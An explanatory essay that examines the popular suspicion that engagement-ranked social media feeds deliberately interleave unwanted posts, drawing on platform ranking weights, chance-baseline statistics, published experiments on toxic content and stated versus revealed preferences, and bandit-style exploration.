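# Do engagement-driven feeds deliberately mix in content people dislike?

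## The claim, and what a feed would look like without any such design

A social media feed is the sequence of posts or videos that a platform chooses and orders for one user. Early feeds mostly showed posts from accounts the user followed. On TikTok's For You page, and increasingly on Instagram, Facebook, YouTube and X (formerly Twitter), software now picks posts and videos from a much larger pool. It ranks them largely by expected engagement, meaning measured behaviour such as watch time, likes, comments, shares and return visits.

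Many users suspect that platforms alternate videos they like with videos they do not want, to keep them scrolling. Such theories come easily to people who cannot see how a feed ranks videos. Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, interviewed 34 users of platforms such as Douyin (the Chinese version of TikTok) and Xiaohongshu. One of them believed that when she rejected a kind of post, the platform was "testing you by slightly reducing the frequency" to find out whether she noticed. She could not have known from her screen whether she was right. A platform may mix good and bad videos deliberately, but a ranking system that often mispredicts what users like would produce much the same feed, and so would rules that exist for some other reason.

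### How a platform builds a feed

Platforms keep many details of their recommender systems private, but the general design is public. In *How Platform Recommenders Work*, Thorburn, Bengani and Stray pieced it together from company posts, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents, and found the same few stages on nearly every platform.

The process starts with everything a user could see. Automated moderation removes some of it, and a fast, rough selection step cuts the rest from perhaps millions of items to about 500 candidates. X (2026), which has published much of the code behind its For You feed, draws candidates from recent posts by accounts the user follows and from strangers' posts that a similarity search matches to the user's past engagement.

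For each candidate, machine-learning models then estimate the probability of every reaction the platform tracks. TikTok lists among its predictions the chance that a user will like, share, finish or skip a video, comment on it, watch it for a certain time, or mark it "Not interested". X's list has fifteen entries, and the last four are hostile: tapping "not interested", blocking the author, muting the author, reporting the post. The ranking system (the software that scores candidates and decides which the user sees next) multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

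score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(share) + … + wₙ × P(not interested)

A feed can give negative weights to reactions that signal disapproval, so a post that many people would probably reject loses points before anyone sees it. X included its actual weights in a code release in August 2026, but held back the systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules, as Kumari reports in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. According to Business Today's *X reveals what makes posts go viral*, a predicted like counted for 0.5, a reply for 5, "not interested" for about −43 and a report for −234. A 1% chance that the user taps "not interested" therefore lowers a post's score by 0.43 points, enough to cancel out an 86% chance of a like or an 8.6% chance of a reply. X has changed its weights since August, according to Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*,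 an unofficial reading of later releases.

X's documentation also says that X chose to have its model score each post using the user's history but none of the other candidates, so the score doesn't depend on which other posts are in the batch. The scoring step therefore can't give a dull post a slot because a funny one comes next. It might still pick up patterns in what the user did after seeing particular posts, since the history is one of its inputs. Anyone who wanted to interleave good and bad posts on purpose would most naturally do it after scoring, in the steps that arrange the list.

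Platforms do take such steps, and they say the purpose is variety. X lowers the scores of repeated posts by one author. According to Thorburn and colleagues, YouTube has experimented with allowing at most *n* of every *m* items to be too similar. TikTok compares consecutive videos and, if some of its top-ranked choices are too alike (for example, if they use the same sound), replaces them with videos from further down the ranking. So platforms openly pass over videos with the highest predicted engagement. TikTok says this spares users repetitive themes and helps them discover new kinds of content, but only the company's word supports that explanation.

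In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan gives another reason for variety. The system is uncertain about what the user wants at that moment, and a varied feed guards against a wrong guess. Suppose the evidence suggests a 55% chance that a user wants only cooking tonight and a 45% chance that they want only football. An all-cooking feed has the best odds for each slot, but it fails completely on 45% of such evenings. Splitting the feed evenly between the two avoids complete failure, but half the posts are then unwanted every evening.

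Nobody disputes that platforms deliberately insert advertisements, which many users would rather not see. Ads are a special case, though, because a separate system chooses them and they earn money directly. The popular suspicion is about the ordinary videos between them.

### What "disliked" can mean

A platform knows its users' tastes only through signals. Explicit signals are direct statements of preference, such as tapping "Not interested", blocking an account or choosing a topic. Implicit signals are ordinary behaviour that suggests a preference, such as watching to the end or swiping away. Platforms rely more on implicit signals because there are far more of them. Narayanan estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, with videos averaging 20 seconds and half of them skipped, leaves a record of over half a million interactions. Very few of those would be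 taps on a rejection button.

"Disliked" can refer to any of four things, and only some of them leave a trace that a ranking system can use.

A user may have *skipped* the video. TikTok (2023) treats its signals as a guide to both the content people like and the content they would "prefer to skip". Of the 34 people Li and colleagues interviewed, 20 ignored posts or swiped past them as a deliberate message to the platform. Several did this to break up a feed that had become too uniform, so the message was not always dislike.

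A user may have *rejected it through a control*. This looks like the cleanest evidence of the four, and 21 of the 34 had marked posts "Not interested". Their reasons included ads, poor quality and plain lack of interest, but again also sameness: one participant rejected posts that resembled each other so that more niche material would appear. Others held back from the button on principle. One thought that if many people marked a post this way, it might not reach those who needed it, and so she just swiped past. (The interviewees were active users, most of them aged 18 to 25, and their numbers say nothing reliable about how often the wider public uses either signal.)

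A user may *later regret* watching a post. Taps and swipes don't record this, so someone has to ask the user afterwards, and the answer may depend on when they ask. Narayanan illustrates this with an example, not a measurement. A TikTok user swipes past a doctor's reminder about flu shots because the doctor doesn't look like a stereotypical medical expert, then lingers on an angry video, enjoying it in the moment but regretting it afterwards.

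Or the user may have watched with anger or disgust. The record can still look like enthusiasm, because an angry reply and a delighted one can both enter the score simply as replies. Ziv Epstein and colleagues compared the feeds of 715 American X users with the values those users stated in a survey. Posts at odds with a user's values were more likely to reach the For You feed than posts in line with them, according to *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a summary from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. The observational study used data from September and October 2024, as Mint's *Not impressed with a political post on X?* reports. X's former head of product has replied that the company has since changed how it handles replies, in a post reproduced in Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*. A clash with someone's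 values is also only a rough measure of dislike, since some people go online to argue and would miss such posts.

The same video can count as liked under one of these meanings and disliked under another. In advice to TikTok users that the Knight First Amendment Institute also published, Narayanan suggests that anyone tempted by a trashy video should watch it as many times as they like and then tap "not interested". A researcher who counts skips would classify that video as liked, perhaps as one of the best-liked of the day, while one who counts rejections would classify it as disliked. A researcher who asked the user the next morning might get either answer. The flu-shot video is the opposite case, because the user skips it at the time but quite possibly approves of it on reflection.

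So "half my feed is stuff I don't like" can't be judged true or false until "don't like" is defined. Below, an item is *unwanted* if the user skips it, rejects it through a control, or says on reflection that they would rather not have seen it. The specific sense is given where the difference matters. Videos watched in anger are discussed separately because they may or may not be unwanted.

### Four claims in one suspicion

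The suspicion contains at least four claims. People usually mean the last one but have evidence only for the first.

1. **Feeds contain unwanted items.** Users' own ratings would establish this, or activity records that show skips and rejections. It is close to certain already. Narayanan puts the rate at which users engage with a recommended post below 1% on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok, as of 2023, and he blames the unpredictability of people rather than bad software. (That does not make the other 95% unwanted. People enjoy plenty of videos without doing anything about it.)

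2. **They contain more unwanted items than prediction error explains.** A prediction error is an item that the system scored highly and the user turned out not to want. To show an excess over that, one needs the scores: did the system show an item while a candidate it rated higher was available? Outsiders rarely see either the scores or the candidates that lost. And a positive finding would not settle much. The variety rules above produce exactly this pattern, as does exploration, which means showing an item partly to learn whether people will like it.

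3. **The unwanted items raise engagement.** This needs an experiment in which chance decides who gets more of them, with watch time or return visits as the outcome. Comparing heavy and light users will not do. If 60% of everybody's feed is unwanted, a person who watches 200 videos a day meets 120 unwanted ones and a person who watches 50 meets 30, and the correlation between scrolling and unwanted videos is perfect although neither person scrolls because of them. The experiment must also separate two effects. An unwanted video might hold attention itself, as an infuriating one can. Or it might hold none and make the user more responsive to the next video, a conjecture for which "tenderising" is a convenient name.

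4. **They are in the feed because they raise engagement.** Even a demonstrated effect could be a side effect. What this claim needs is evidence about causes: documents in which designers choose the mixture for that purpose, or code that inserts it, or proof that an automated process settled on the mixture because the engagement figures improved. Whether the automated case deserves the word "deliberately" is a question in itself. The useful counterfactual is the same for all of them. If unwanted items stopped raising engagement tomorrow, would the platform stop showing them?

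The fourth claim entails the other three, but none of them entails the fourth. Most arguments on the subject go wrong by taking an experience that supports the first claim (a bad video, then a good one, then two bad ones) and treating it as support for the fourth. How strongly that experience supports the fourth claim depends on how often it would occur if nobody arranged it.

### The chance baseline

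In a hypothetical feed with no design in its order, each video has a 0.4 probability of being liked and a 0.6 probability of being unwanted, regardless of which videos came before it. These figures are invented, but the same point would hold with any others.

The wait for a liked video, counting the liked one, averages 1/0.4 = 2.5 videos. So a user typically sees one or two duds and then something good, which is about what people describe when they say the app seems to ration the good ones. The wait varies a lot. The chance that any given five videos in a row are all unwanted is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. Over 100 videos, a user can expect about three separate runs of five or more duds, and the chance of having no such run is only about 2%. It is therefore ordinary for a user to hit five bad videos in a row, nearly give up, and then see a great one.

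A switch occurs when a liked video follows an unwanted one or the reverse. Two neighbouring videos differ with probability 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. A hundred videos have 99 neighbouring pairs, so the expected number of switches is 99 × 0.48, or about 47.5, which is nearly half of all swipes. The standard deviation is a little over 5, so anything from about 37 to 58 switches is an ordinary result.

Irregular alternation between posts people like and dislike therefore doesn't have to be designed. Users would see it even if nothing in the feed aimed to produce it, and if anything, a feed that rarely switched between the two would need explaining.

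### Why real feeds depart from the baseline

No real feed is this simple, because neither tastes nor rankings are independent from one video to the next.

Most of the obvious departures reduce switching. Moods last for more than one video, so a tired or irritable user may dislike nearly everything for ten minutes and skip many videos in a row. Ranking systems also react to what the user has just done. One participant told Li and colleagues that after he watched a couple of videos about OpenAI, the platform flooded him with material about AI. Another had searched repeatedly for one anime series, moved on to a different one, and kept getting the old one. Repeated recommendations like these produce a run of liked videos while the user is interested in the topic, and a run of unwanted ones once the interest fades.

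Variety rules can make a feed more regular than chance would. Imagine a user who currently enjoys only cooking videos, on a platform whose rules forbid two similar videos in a row. Cooking can fill at most every second slot, so liked and unwanted videos will alternate with a regularity that chance would almost never produce, and the user will conclude that somebody planned it. The rule was planned, but to avoid monotony, and the unwanted videos are there because the system had to put something between two cooking videos. Ads at regular intervals have a similar effect for users who don't want them.

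The table shows how such departures change the count when 40% of the videos are liked overall. The figures are again invented.

| What 100 videos are like | Expected switches |
|---|---|
| Each video independent of the last | 47.5 |
| First 50 videos 60% liked, last 50 only 20% liked | about 40 |
| Chance of liking is 58% after a liked video, 28% after an unwanted one | about 33 |
| Chance of liking is 22% after a liked video, 52% after an unwanted one | about 62 |
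| Exactly 40 liked videos, never two together, duds at both ends | 80 |

Excess alternation would look like the last two rows of the table, where the next video is less likely than usual to please after a liked one and more likely after an unwanted one. Users could test for this by logging each video as liked or unwanted, counting the switches, and shuffling the log many times by computer to see whether the real order has more switches than nearly all of the shuffled ones. A hundred videos are enough to detect the patterns in those two rows, but detecting a surplus of 10% over chance with reasonable confidence takes roughly a thousand. It would be better to shuffle only within short stretches, because a drift from a good half hour to a bad one lowers the number of switches and could hide real alternation within each.

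A clear surplus would be interesting, but the variety rule would still be the first explanation to consider. To rule it out, researchers would have to show that the alternation persists among dissimilar videos after removing ads. They would also want signs that the system had rated the unwanted videos poorly before showing them, since a platform that expected people to like those videos would not be placing bad ones on purpose.

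A feed with no surplus would not prove that the platform isn't mixing in unwanted videos, either. Suppose a company found that people scrolled longer when 60% of the videos were unwanted than when 50% were, and added the extra ones at random positions. Logging and shuffling the feed can reveal alternation, but would not detect this change, because the order would match the chance baseline for a feed with 40% liked videos. Showing that the share of unwanted videos is higher than it needed to be requires a comparison with a feed the same user might have had under a different ranking.

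## Content that people do not want but still engage with

A feed that ranks by engagement treats what people do as evidence of what they want. Economists call a preference inferred from someone's choices a *revealed preference*, and one that the person reports when asked a *stated preference*. When the two agree, unwanted videos are ordinary prediction errors that better predictions will remove. But a system that predicts behaviour perfectly can still fill the feed with videos that users would reject on reflection if their revealed and stated preferences differ.

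### How a longer session can leave a user worse off

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) describe a party guest who absent-mindedly finishes a bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping somebody will move it out of reach. To study the same mistake on a platform, they model a user with two selves. The impulsive self reacts to whatever is on the screen, and the reflective self judges whether the session is worth the time. The model measures benefit to the user only by the reflective self's judgement.

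A session in this model has two phases. In the first, the reflective self is still getting something out of the feed. Each video has an average value v and costs W, the value of whatever the user would otherwise be doing. After each video there is a probability q that the user still wants more, so this phase lasts 1/(1 − q) videos on average. Then the reflective self has had enough, but the user may not be able to stop. Each video has a probability p of hooking the impulsive self, which goes straight on to the next one, and the user can leave only after a video that fails to hook. This adds p/(1 − p) videos on average, each of which costs W and gives nothing back. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. Adding the two phases together gives:

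videos per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit per session = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the benefit would be negative, the reflective self predicts this and the user doesn't open the app. The platform can observe the first quantity but not the second. The table uses invented numbers to show the consequences when v = 3, W = 1 and, except in the last row, q = 0.8.

| Feed | Videos per session | Benefit per session |
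|---|---|---|
| Nothing moreish (p = 0) | 5 | 10 |
| Quite moreish (p = 0.8) | 9 | 6 |
| Very moreish (p = 0.9) | 14 | 1 |
| Slightly more moreish still (p = 0.92) | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |
| Nothing moreish, but interest lasts longer (q = 0.89) | about 9 | about 18 |

Suppose the platform starts from the first row and makes a change that lengthens sessions from five videos to nine. The user may now be worse off, as in the second row, or much better off, as in the last. The platform can't tell which from session length alone. If it keeps making the content more moreish, sessions get longer until the user abruptly quits, and they are longest when the user gains nothing.

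In this model, if the videos that hook people are also more enjoyable, the benefit to users can rise with engagement before it falls. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the most engaging feed can differ from the most beneficial one for two possible reasons. The engaging feed may be more moreish, or it may hold the user's interest for longer while giving less value per video, like a long series of tutorials where one short tutorial would do. If none of the available content is very moreish and all of it has similar value, maximising engagement comes close to maximising benefit. The platform in the model also tries to make its users happy, so its feed can fail to maximise their benefit without anyone intending to exploit them.

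Kleinberg and colleagues also show that when a feed draws at random from several kinds of content, the user in their model behaves as if every video had the average properties of the mixture. For example, a feed might mix good videos (v = 3, p = 0) with videos that are worthless on reflection but very hard to leave (v = 0, p = 0.95), with q = 0.8 for both. Sessions last five videos if the feed has only good videos, and the user never opens the app if it has only worthless ones. Sessions are longest, at 6.2 videos, when about 58% of the feed is worthless.

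A system that adjusted the proportions to lengthen sessions would settle on roughly that mixture, which closely resembles what suspicious users describe. But in the model, the worthless videos lengthen the session because they are hard to leave, and the good ones give the user a reason to open the app. Neither kind makes the other more appealing. The order doesn't matter either, because the model treats each video's effect as independent of its neighbours. The model shows that engagement ranking could produce a feed like this, but finding out whether it does would require data from real feeds.

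### What Twitter's ranking added

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's personalised feed with the latest tweets from accounts the same users followed. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users, some of whom took part more than once. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had chosen for each user, hiding the page so that the user couldn't read them yet. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. They left out advertisements, shuffled the two sets together and asked the user about every tweet. They had preregistered the study by publishing their planned outcomes and analysis in advance.

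Of the political tweets the algorithm picked, 62% expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed. Across all tweets, authors expressed more anger in the algorithm's selection (by 0.47 standard deviations), and readers felt more anger (by 0.27). Readers also felt slightly happier (by 0.12), so the algorithm was selecting for emotion in general as well as for anger.

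For each tweet, users also said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. They rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological feed. Milli and colleagues point out that the overall gain is small for a system with a large effect on how much time people spend on the platform. A more recent randomised experiment on X, summarised by Nature Asia, likewise found that people assigned to the algorithmic feed engaged more than those assigned to a chronological one.

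For political posts, Twitter's ranking gave people more of what they said they didn't want than a chronological feed would have. Across the feed as a whole, though, the ranking matched users' stated preferences slightly better than the chronological feed did. The study didn't record how users behaved towards each tweet, so it can't show that the tweets they rejected were the ones that held their attention. Some of the political gap may also come from strangers' tweets, since the chronological feed contained only accounts the user followed. In addition, 78% of the participants leaned Democrat, a higher share than among Twitter users generally.

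Milli and colleagues then ranked tweets by stated preference. They took the roughly twenty tweets each user had rated, sorted them by whether the user had answered "yes", "indifferent" or "no", and kept the top ten. The resulting feed had less anger, partisanship and hostility than Twitter's own selection, and users had reported feeling happier after reading its tweets.

However, ranking this way might build echo chambers, in which people mostly meet views they already hold. Nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other political side, and nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. Twitter's algorithm, by contrast, had raised the other side's share of political tweets from 11% to 16%.

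This exploratory exercise used a very small pool of tweets, about half of which an engagement algorithm had picked. Users might welcome polite posts from political opponents, but the pool may have contained few of them. Even within this pool, Milli and colleagues found a way to avoid reinforcing echo chambers. When two tweets had the same rating, they chose the one without hostility towards political opponents. This satisfied stated preferences just as well and greatly reduced divisive content. Nobody scrolled through either version, so the effect on engagement is unknown.

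### Do hostile posts keep people scrolling?

*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube with 742 people, most of them recruited through Twitter advertisements in July 2022. A browser extension recorded everyone's activity for two weeks. It then hid toxic posts and comments from 391 of them, chosen at random, for six weeks without telling them.

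The extension used software that estimates what fraction of human raters would call a text toxic, defined as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough that it might drive someone out of a discussion. It hid anything that scored above 0.3. This removed 6.6% of what the platforms tried to show users on desktop computers and cut the average toxicity of what users saw by 73%.

People used the platforms a little less as a result. On Facebook they spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day (a 9% drop) and got through 23% fewer posts and comments, even counting the hidden ones. They also saw 27% fewer advertisements there. On YouTube they spent 0.6 fewer minutes a day (about 7%). Time on Twitter didn't change detectably, but people opened it less often and saw 6% fewer advertisements.

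These effects are modest. People in the hiding group spent an extra 1.8 minutes a day on other sites such as Reddit, about the same amount of time they had cut from Facebook and YouTube. Toxic posts seem to affect which site people scroll on more than how long they scroll in total. But a platform that sells advertisements still benefits from keeping users away from competitors.

One objection is that any change to a feed optimised for engagement might reduce engagement, whatever the hidden posts contained. The experiment had no third group with random posts hidden, which would have tested this directly. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues point to an earlier Facebook experiment that reduced posts from like-minded sources without changing how long people spent on the site. They also ran a survey experiment in which 4,120 people read posts of varying toxicity and could click to see the comments.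 People who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to click, an increase of 18%, although clicking took time and earned them nothing.

The Decoder describes an experiment on X with a similar result. The experiment used software to flag hostile political posts, removing them from some people's feeds and promoting them in others'. People whose feeds had these posts removed spent slightly less time on the site and gave fewer likes.

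So hostile posts probably raise engagement, but they are not necessarily unwanted. The survey also asked people how much money they would need to read similar posts again. They seemed to want more for a hateful post than for a comparable neutral one, which fits with people engaging with posts they would rather not see, though the evidence was only suggestive. They asked for no more to read a post with swearing than to read a milder version, and they found the profane post more entertaining, so it may just be popular.

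A later trial makes it even harder to treat "toxic" as another word for "unwanted". In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) hid toxic posts on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks in a study of 664 people. Hiding these posts raised symptoms of anxiety and depression by 0.15 standard deviations and loneliness by 0.34. Unlike the earlier trial, this one included a group with random posts hidden, and their mental health didn't change. Most of the hidden political posts with a recognisable side came from the user's own side, and the harm was greater for people who saw a lot of posts from peers rather than from celebrities or organisations, so the filter may have been hiding what their friends were arguing about.

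### Other people's engagement

In the two-selves model, users see unwanted posts because of their own weaknesses. An experiment on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds, suggests that other people's behaviour can have the same effect.

In *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026), Brady, Doyle and colleagues assigned participants to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 American election. The first was chronological. The second, which the researchers built to resemble commercial feeds, ranked posts by expected engagement. The third reduced the influence of the extreme accounts that engagement ranking tends to amplify, without assessing the content of posts. The study had 2,000 participants, according to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), which comes from the business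 school where several of the researchers work. After the election, participants with the engagement feed saw 57.3% more political posts than those with the chronological feed. The redesigned feed showed less political and toxic material than the engagement feed, and people said they enjoyed the platform more.

Hardly anyone in the study interacted with toxic posts, whichever feed they had. According to Brady, a small minority writes and responds to such posts, and ranking systems then spread them to everyone else because they have attracted so much engagement. Those other users see the posts because strangers fought over them, not because they gave in to an impulse themselves. This is a kind of prediction error that favours whatever provokes the most active users.

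The result doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that toxic posts raise engagement. The Bluesky team collected likes, comments, shares and new posts, but someone can read a long quarrel without doing any of those things. It may also matter that the team filtered out hate speech before ranking, so the most hostile posts were probably missing from all three feeds.

Brady told Kellogg Insight that people didn't leave the redesigned feed out of boredom, and that the supposed trade-off between removing divisive content and keeping users may therefore be overstated. The experiment is weak evidence for that, because its instructions required participants to log in twice a day and to post, like, share or comment at least three times a week. They couldn't easily stop using the feed even if it bored them. Their ratings of how much they enjoyed it are more informative, because the instructions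 didn't dictate those ratings.

### Replies to posts that users object to

As noted earlier, X's For You feed favours posts at odds with what users say they value. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), which reported that finding, suggests more specifically that the problem lies in how the algorithm treats different kinds of engagement. Participants installed an extension that collected both their For You and Following feeds, Engadget reports, and filled in a questionnaire on 19 basic values.

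In Fast Company Middle East's *Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike*, the researchers report that most of the accounts users followed matched their values, and that users engaged with plenty of posts they agreed with, mainly by liking them. These findings ruled out the simpler explanations that users followed accounts that clashed with their values or engaged only with posts they disagreed with. But when users wrote a reply, it was often to a post that clashed with their values, and X gives more weight to a reply than to a like.

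Replies made up just 6.8% of interactions, according to Slashdot's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*. A rough calculation shows how much that small share could matter. Under the weights X released in August 2026, a predicted reply counted ten times as much as a predicted like. If 6.8% of a user's interactions were replies and all the rest were likes, replies would supply about 42% of the combined score. (The feeds in the study date from 2024, so this only illustrates the scale.)

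A system with those weights could show users more posts that anger them even if all its predictions were accurate. When it correctly predicts that a user will reply to a post, even an angry reply counts as evidence for showing more posts like it. The idea of two selves is hardly needed to explain this, because a calm, considered rebuttal would have the same effect.

The study can't establish how much of the mismatch this loop causes, because it observed feeds without changing the weights. It also found that the algorithm tended to amplify posts about tradition, obeying rules and keeping society safe, and to demote posts about caring for others and protecting nature. This tilt would clash with some people's values even if the algorithm learned nothing from their replies. It might also partly explain why the mismatch was more than four times as large for Democrats as for Republicans. The researchers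 think Democrats object more to the posts they reply to. According to Slashdot, the news site 404 Media suggested that X may simply have more right-wing content. Lowering the weight on replies for a random half of users would help to separate these explanations.

### Engaging is not the same as interleaved

Even if unwanted posts can raise engagement, the experiments don't show that platforms place them between good ones for that purpose, because none varied the order of posts while keeping the posts themselves the same. Milli and colleagues shuffled the tweets before anyone rated them, which suited their question but removed any effect of the original order. The toxicity experiment measured each person's total activity over whole days, so a drop in daily use could mean either that toxic posts had held attention themselves or that they had made people more responsive to the next post.

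The limited evidence favours the first explanation. People in the survey experiment clicked on the comments under the toxic posts they were reading, so the toxic posts themselves drew the engagement. Likewise, each reply on X raises the predicted value of similar posts, which can then reach the top of the feed on their own scores, whether or not anything good follows them.

If hostile posts are engaging on their own, a platform would gain by showing them wherever they score highly, even several in a row. If they instead work by making the next post more appealing, they should appear just before something the user likes, and removing them should reduce engagement with that next post in particular. Researchers with detailed browsing logs could look for this second effect by comparing how people respond to similar harmless posts after a toxic post and after a neutral one.

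This mechanism also doesn't explain a large part of what users complain about. A dull video that the user skips after one second can't hold attention the way an infuriating post can, so a finding about angry arguments on Twitter does little to explain why a TikTok feed might contain a boring dance video between two good recipes.

### Stated preferences can mislead too

Much of this evidence depends on trusting what people say about posts over what they do with them. A platform could reasonably object that people give respectable answers in surveys, and that their behavior shows what they really like. The two-selves model can't settle this, because it assumes that the reflective self is right.

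Some survey answers express what users think feeds should show rather than what they enjoy. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young adults, found that participants clearly distinguished between posts that attract engagement and posts that an ideal feed would put first. But their views about the ideal feed partly reflected concerns about what other people should see. Someone can sincerely believe that feeds should contain more serious news and still not want to read it after work.

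A feed that follows people's stated wishes may also be no better for them, or for anyone else, than one that follows their behaviour. Users in the Twitter study would have kept attacks on their opponents and dropped attacks on themselves. The trial that made people lonelier also suggests that people can misjudge what is good for them. Most would probably have guessed that a less hostile feed would be good for them, although the trial relied on raters' judgements of toxicity rather than the participants' own wishes.

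The same objection applies to clicks, which may show only that a headline was confusing or an argument was hard to ignore. Some stated preferences are also stable enough to build a feed on. In the experiments in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), with 141 and 250 participants, users set weights on values they cared about and software ranked posts accordingly. The resulting feeds matched users' values and differed substantially from engagement-driven ones. These results don't show whether users would be glad of such a feed after a month.

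Milli and colleagues would still use engagement data, because clicks are plentiful while surveys are sparse and expensive. They suggest using the surveys to learn which kinds of engagement indicate that someone values a post. Some rarer action, for instance, might turn out to be a much better indicator than a reply.

Kleinberg and colleagues also suggest that platforms ask people how long they want a session on the app to last and compare their answers with how long they do spend. In the model, the difference is the p/(1 − p) extra videos the user watches after they have had enough, so it measures moreishness fairly directly. The platform could also check whether people are more satisfied after longer sessions. If satisfaction rises with session length at first and then falls, the content is probably valuable but hard to stop watching. However, Kleinberg and colleagues warn against just minimising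 unwanted time, because it is also zero for a user who never opens the app.

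## Showing items in order to learn what people like

A platform earns almost nothing from a dance video that the user skips after one second, but the video can still be worth showing if the platform doesn't know whether the user likes dance. A ranking system relies on people's reactions, so it learns little about topics it never shows. *Exploration* means showing items to fill these gaps, while *exploitation* means showing items because the system already predicts that the user will engage with them. A feed has a limited number of slots, so more exploration means less exploitation.

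### How a system decides when to experiment

Statisticians call this trade-off the *multi-armed bandit* problem, after "one-armed bandit", an old nickname for a slot machine. A gambler faces several slot machines that pay out at different rates. She doesn't know the rates, so she has to choose between the machine that has paid best so far and those she has hardly tried. A platform faces the same choice among topics or videos for its feed, where the payout is a like, a completed view or whatever else the platform counts as a success.

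*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) works through a case with three options, which could be topics in a feed. For example, a user might have liked 600 of 1,000 football videos, 400 of 1,000 cooking videos and 2 of 5 gardening videos.

A *greedy* rule always shows the topic with the best record, so this user would see only football. Ignoring cooking makes sense, because after 1,000 videos there is no real doubt that the user likes it less. But five videos are too few to judge gardening, which could easily be the user's favourite. When Russo and colleagues simulated three options with success rates of 90%, 80% and 70%, the greedy rule sometimes settled permanently on a worse option because that option happened to succeed first.

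An *epsilon-greedy* rule usually makes the greedy choice, but with a small probability ε it picks a topic at random. If ε is 10%, each of the three topics gets a third of that 10%. The system will eventually learn about gardening, but it will keep showing cooking at the same rate forever, even though it has nothing left to learn about that topic.

*Thompson sampling*, which dates from a 1933 proposal for clinical trials, directs the experiments to where they could be useful. For each slot in the feed, the system does the following:

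1. For each topic, it works out which like rates are plausible given the evidence. With S likes and F failures so far, and no opinion to begin with, the plausible rates follow a curve known as the Beta(S + 1, F + 1) distribution. The curve is very narrow for football and wide for gardening.
2. It draws one rate at random from each topic's curve.
3. It shows a video from the topic with the highest draw.
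4. It adds the user's reaction to that topic's record.

Gardening wins the draw about 18% of the time, which is also the probability, given the evidence, that it is the user's favourite of the three. The table compares the feeds the three rules would produce.

| Rule | Football | Cooking | Gardening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Epsilon-greedy (ε = 10%) | 93.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
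| Thompson sampling | 82% | about 0% | 18% |

If the user keeps liking two of every five gardening videos, gardening's share under Thompson sampling falls to about 3.5% after the system has shown 20 of them, and below 1% after 50. So the rule can put a lot of unwanted videos in a feed at first, but it phases them out automatically. According to Russo and colleagues, companies including Google, Twitter, LinkedIn and Netflix have used Thompson sampling for various purposes.

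*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) proves a limit on the losses from this kind of learning for K options and T rounds, which here would be K topics and T videos. Compared with always showing the best topic, the expected number of likes lost grows no faster than √(KT ln T), apart from a constant factor. The limit on the average loss per video therefore shrinks towards zero as the number of videos grows, and is nearly eight times smaller at 100,000 videos than at 1,000. The proof assumes that each topic's like rate never changes.

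### What a trial costs the user

Suppose a user likes half the videos on a topic that the platform knows well and skips the rest. The platform has never shown this user a certain other topic. Judging by similar users, there is a 10% chance that the user would like 90% of the videos on it, and a 90% chance that they would like only 10%. The expected like rate for the untried topic is:

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18

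This is far below 0.5, so a greedy system would never try it. But if five trial videos are enough to reveal the true rate, a trial soon pays for itself:

cost of the trial = 5 × (0.5 − 0.18) = 1.6 likes

gain per later video = 0.1 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.04 likes

later videos needed to break even = 1.6 / 0.04 = 40

A user who watches 200 videos a day gets through 40 within the day, so the trial is well worth running for the platform and, on average, for users. But only one such user in ten benefits. The other nine turn out to dislike the new topic. Each of them sees about 4.5 unwanted videos out of five, compared with 2.5 for the familiar topic, and gets nothing in return. The tenth gains 0.4 likes on every later video, or about 80 a day.

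Those nine users would be right to say that the platform showed them videos it didn't expect them to like, and that it did so to raise engagement in the long run. In practice, too, items chosen for exploration "frequently mismatch with the user's interests", according to *An Empirical Analysis on Transparent Algorithmic Exploration in Recommender Systems* (2021). But the platform gains nothing from the mismatch itself. If it knew in advance how each user would react, it would show the new topic only to the tenth.

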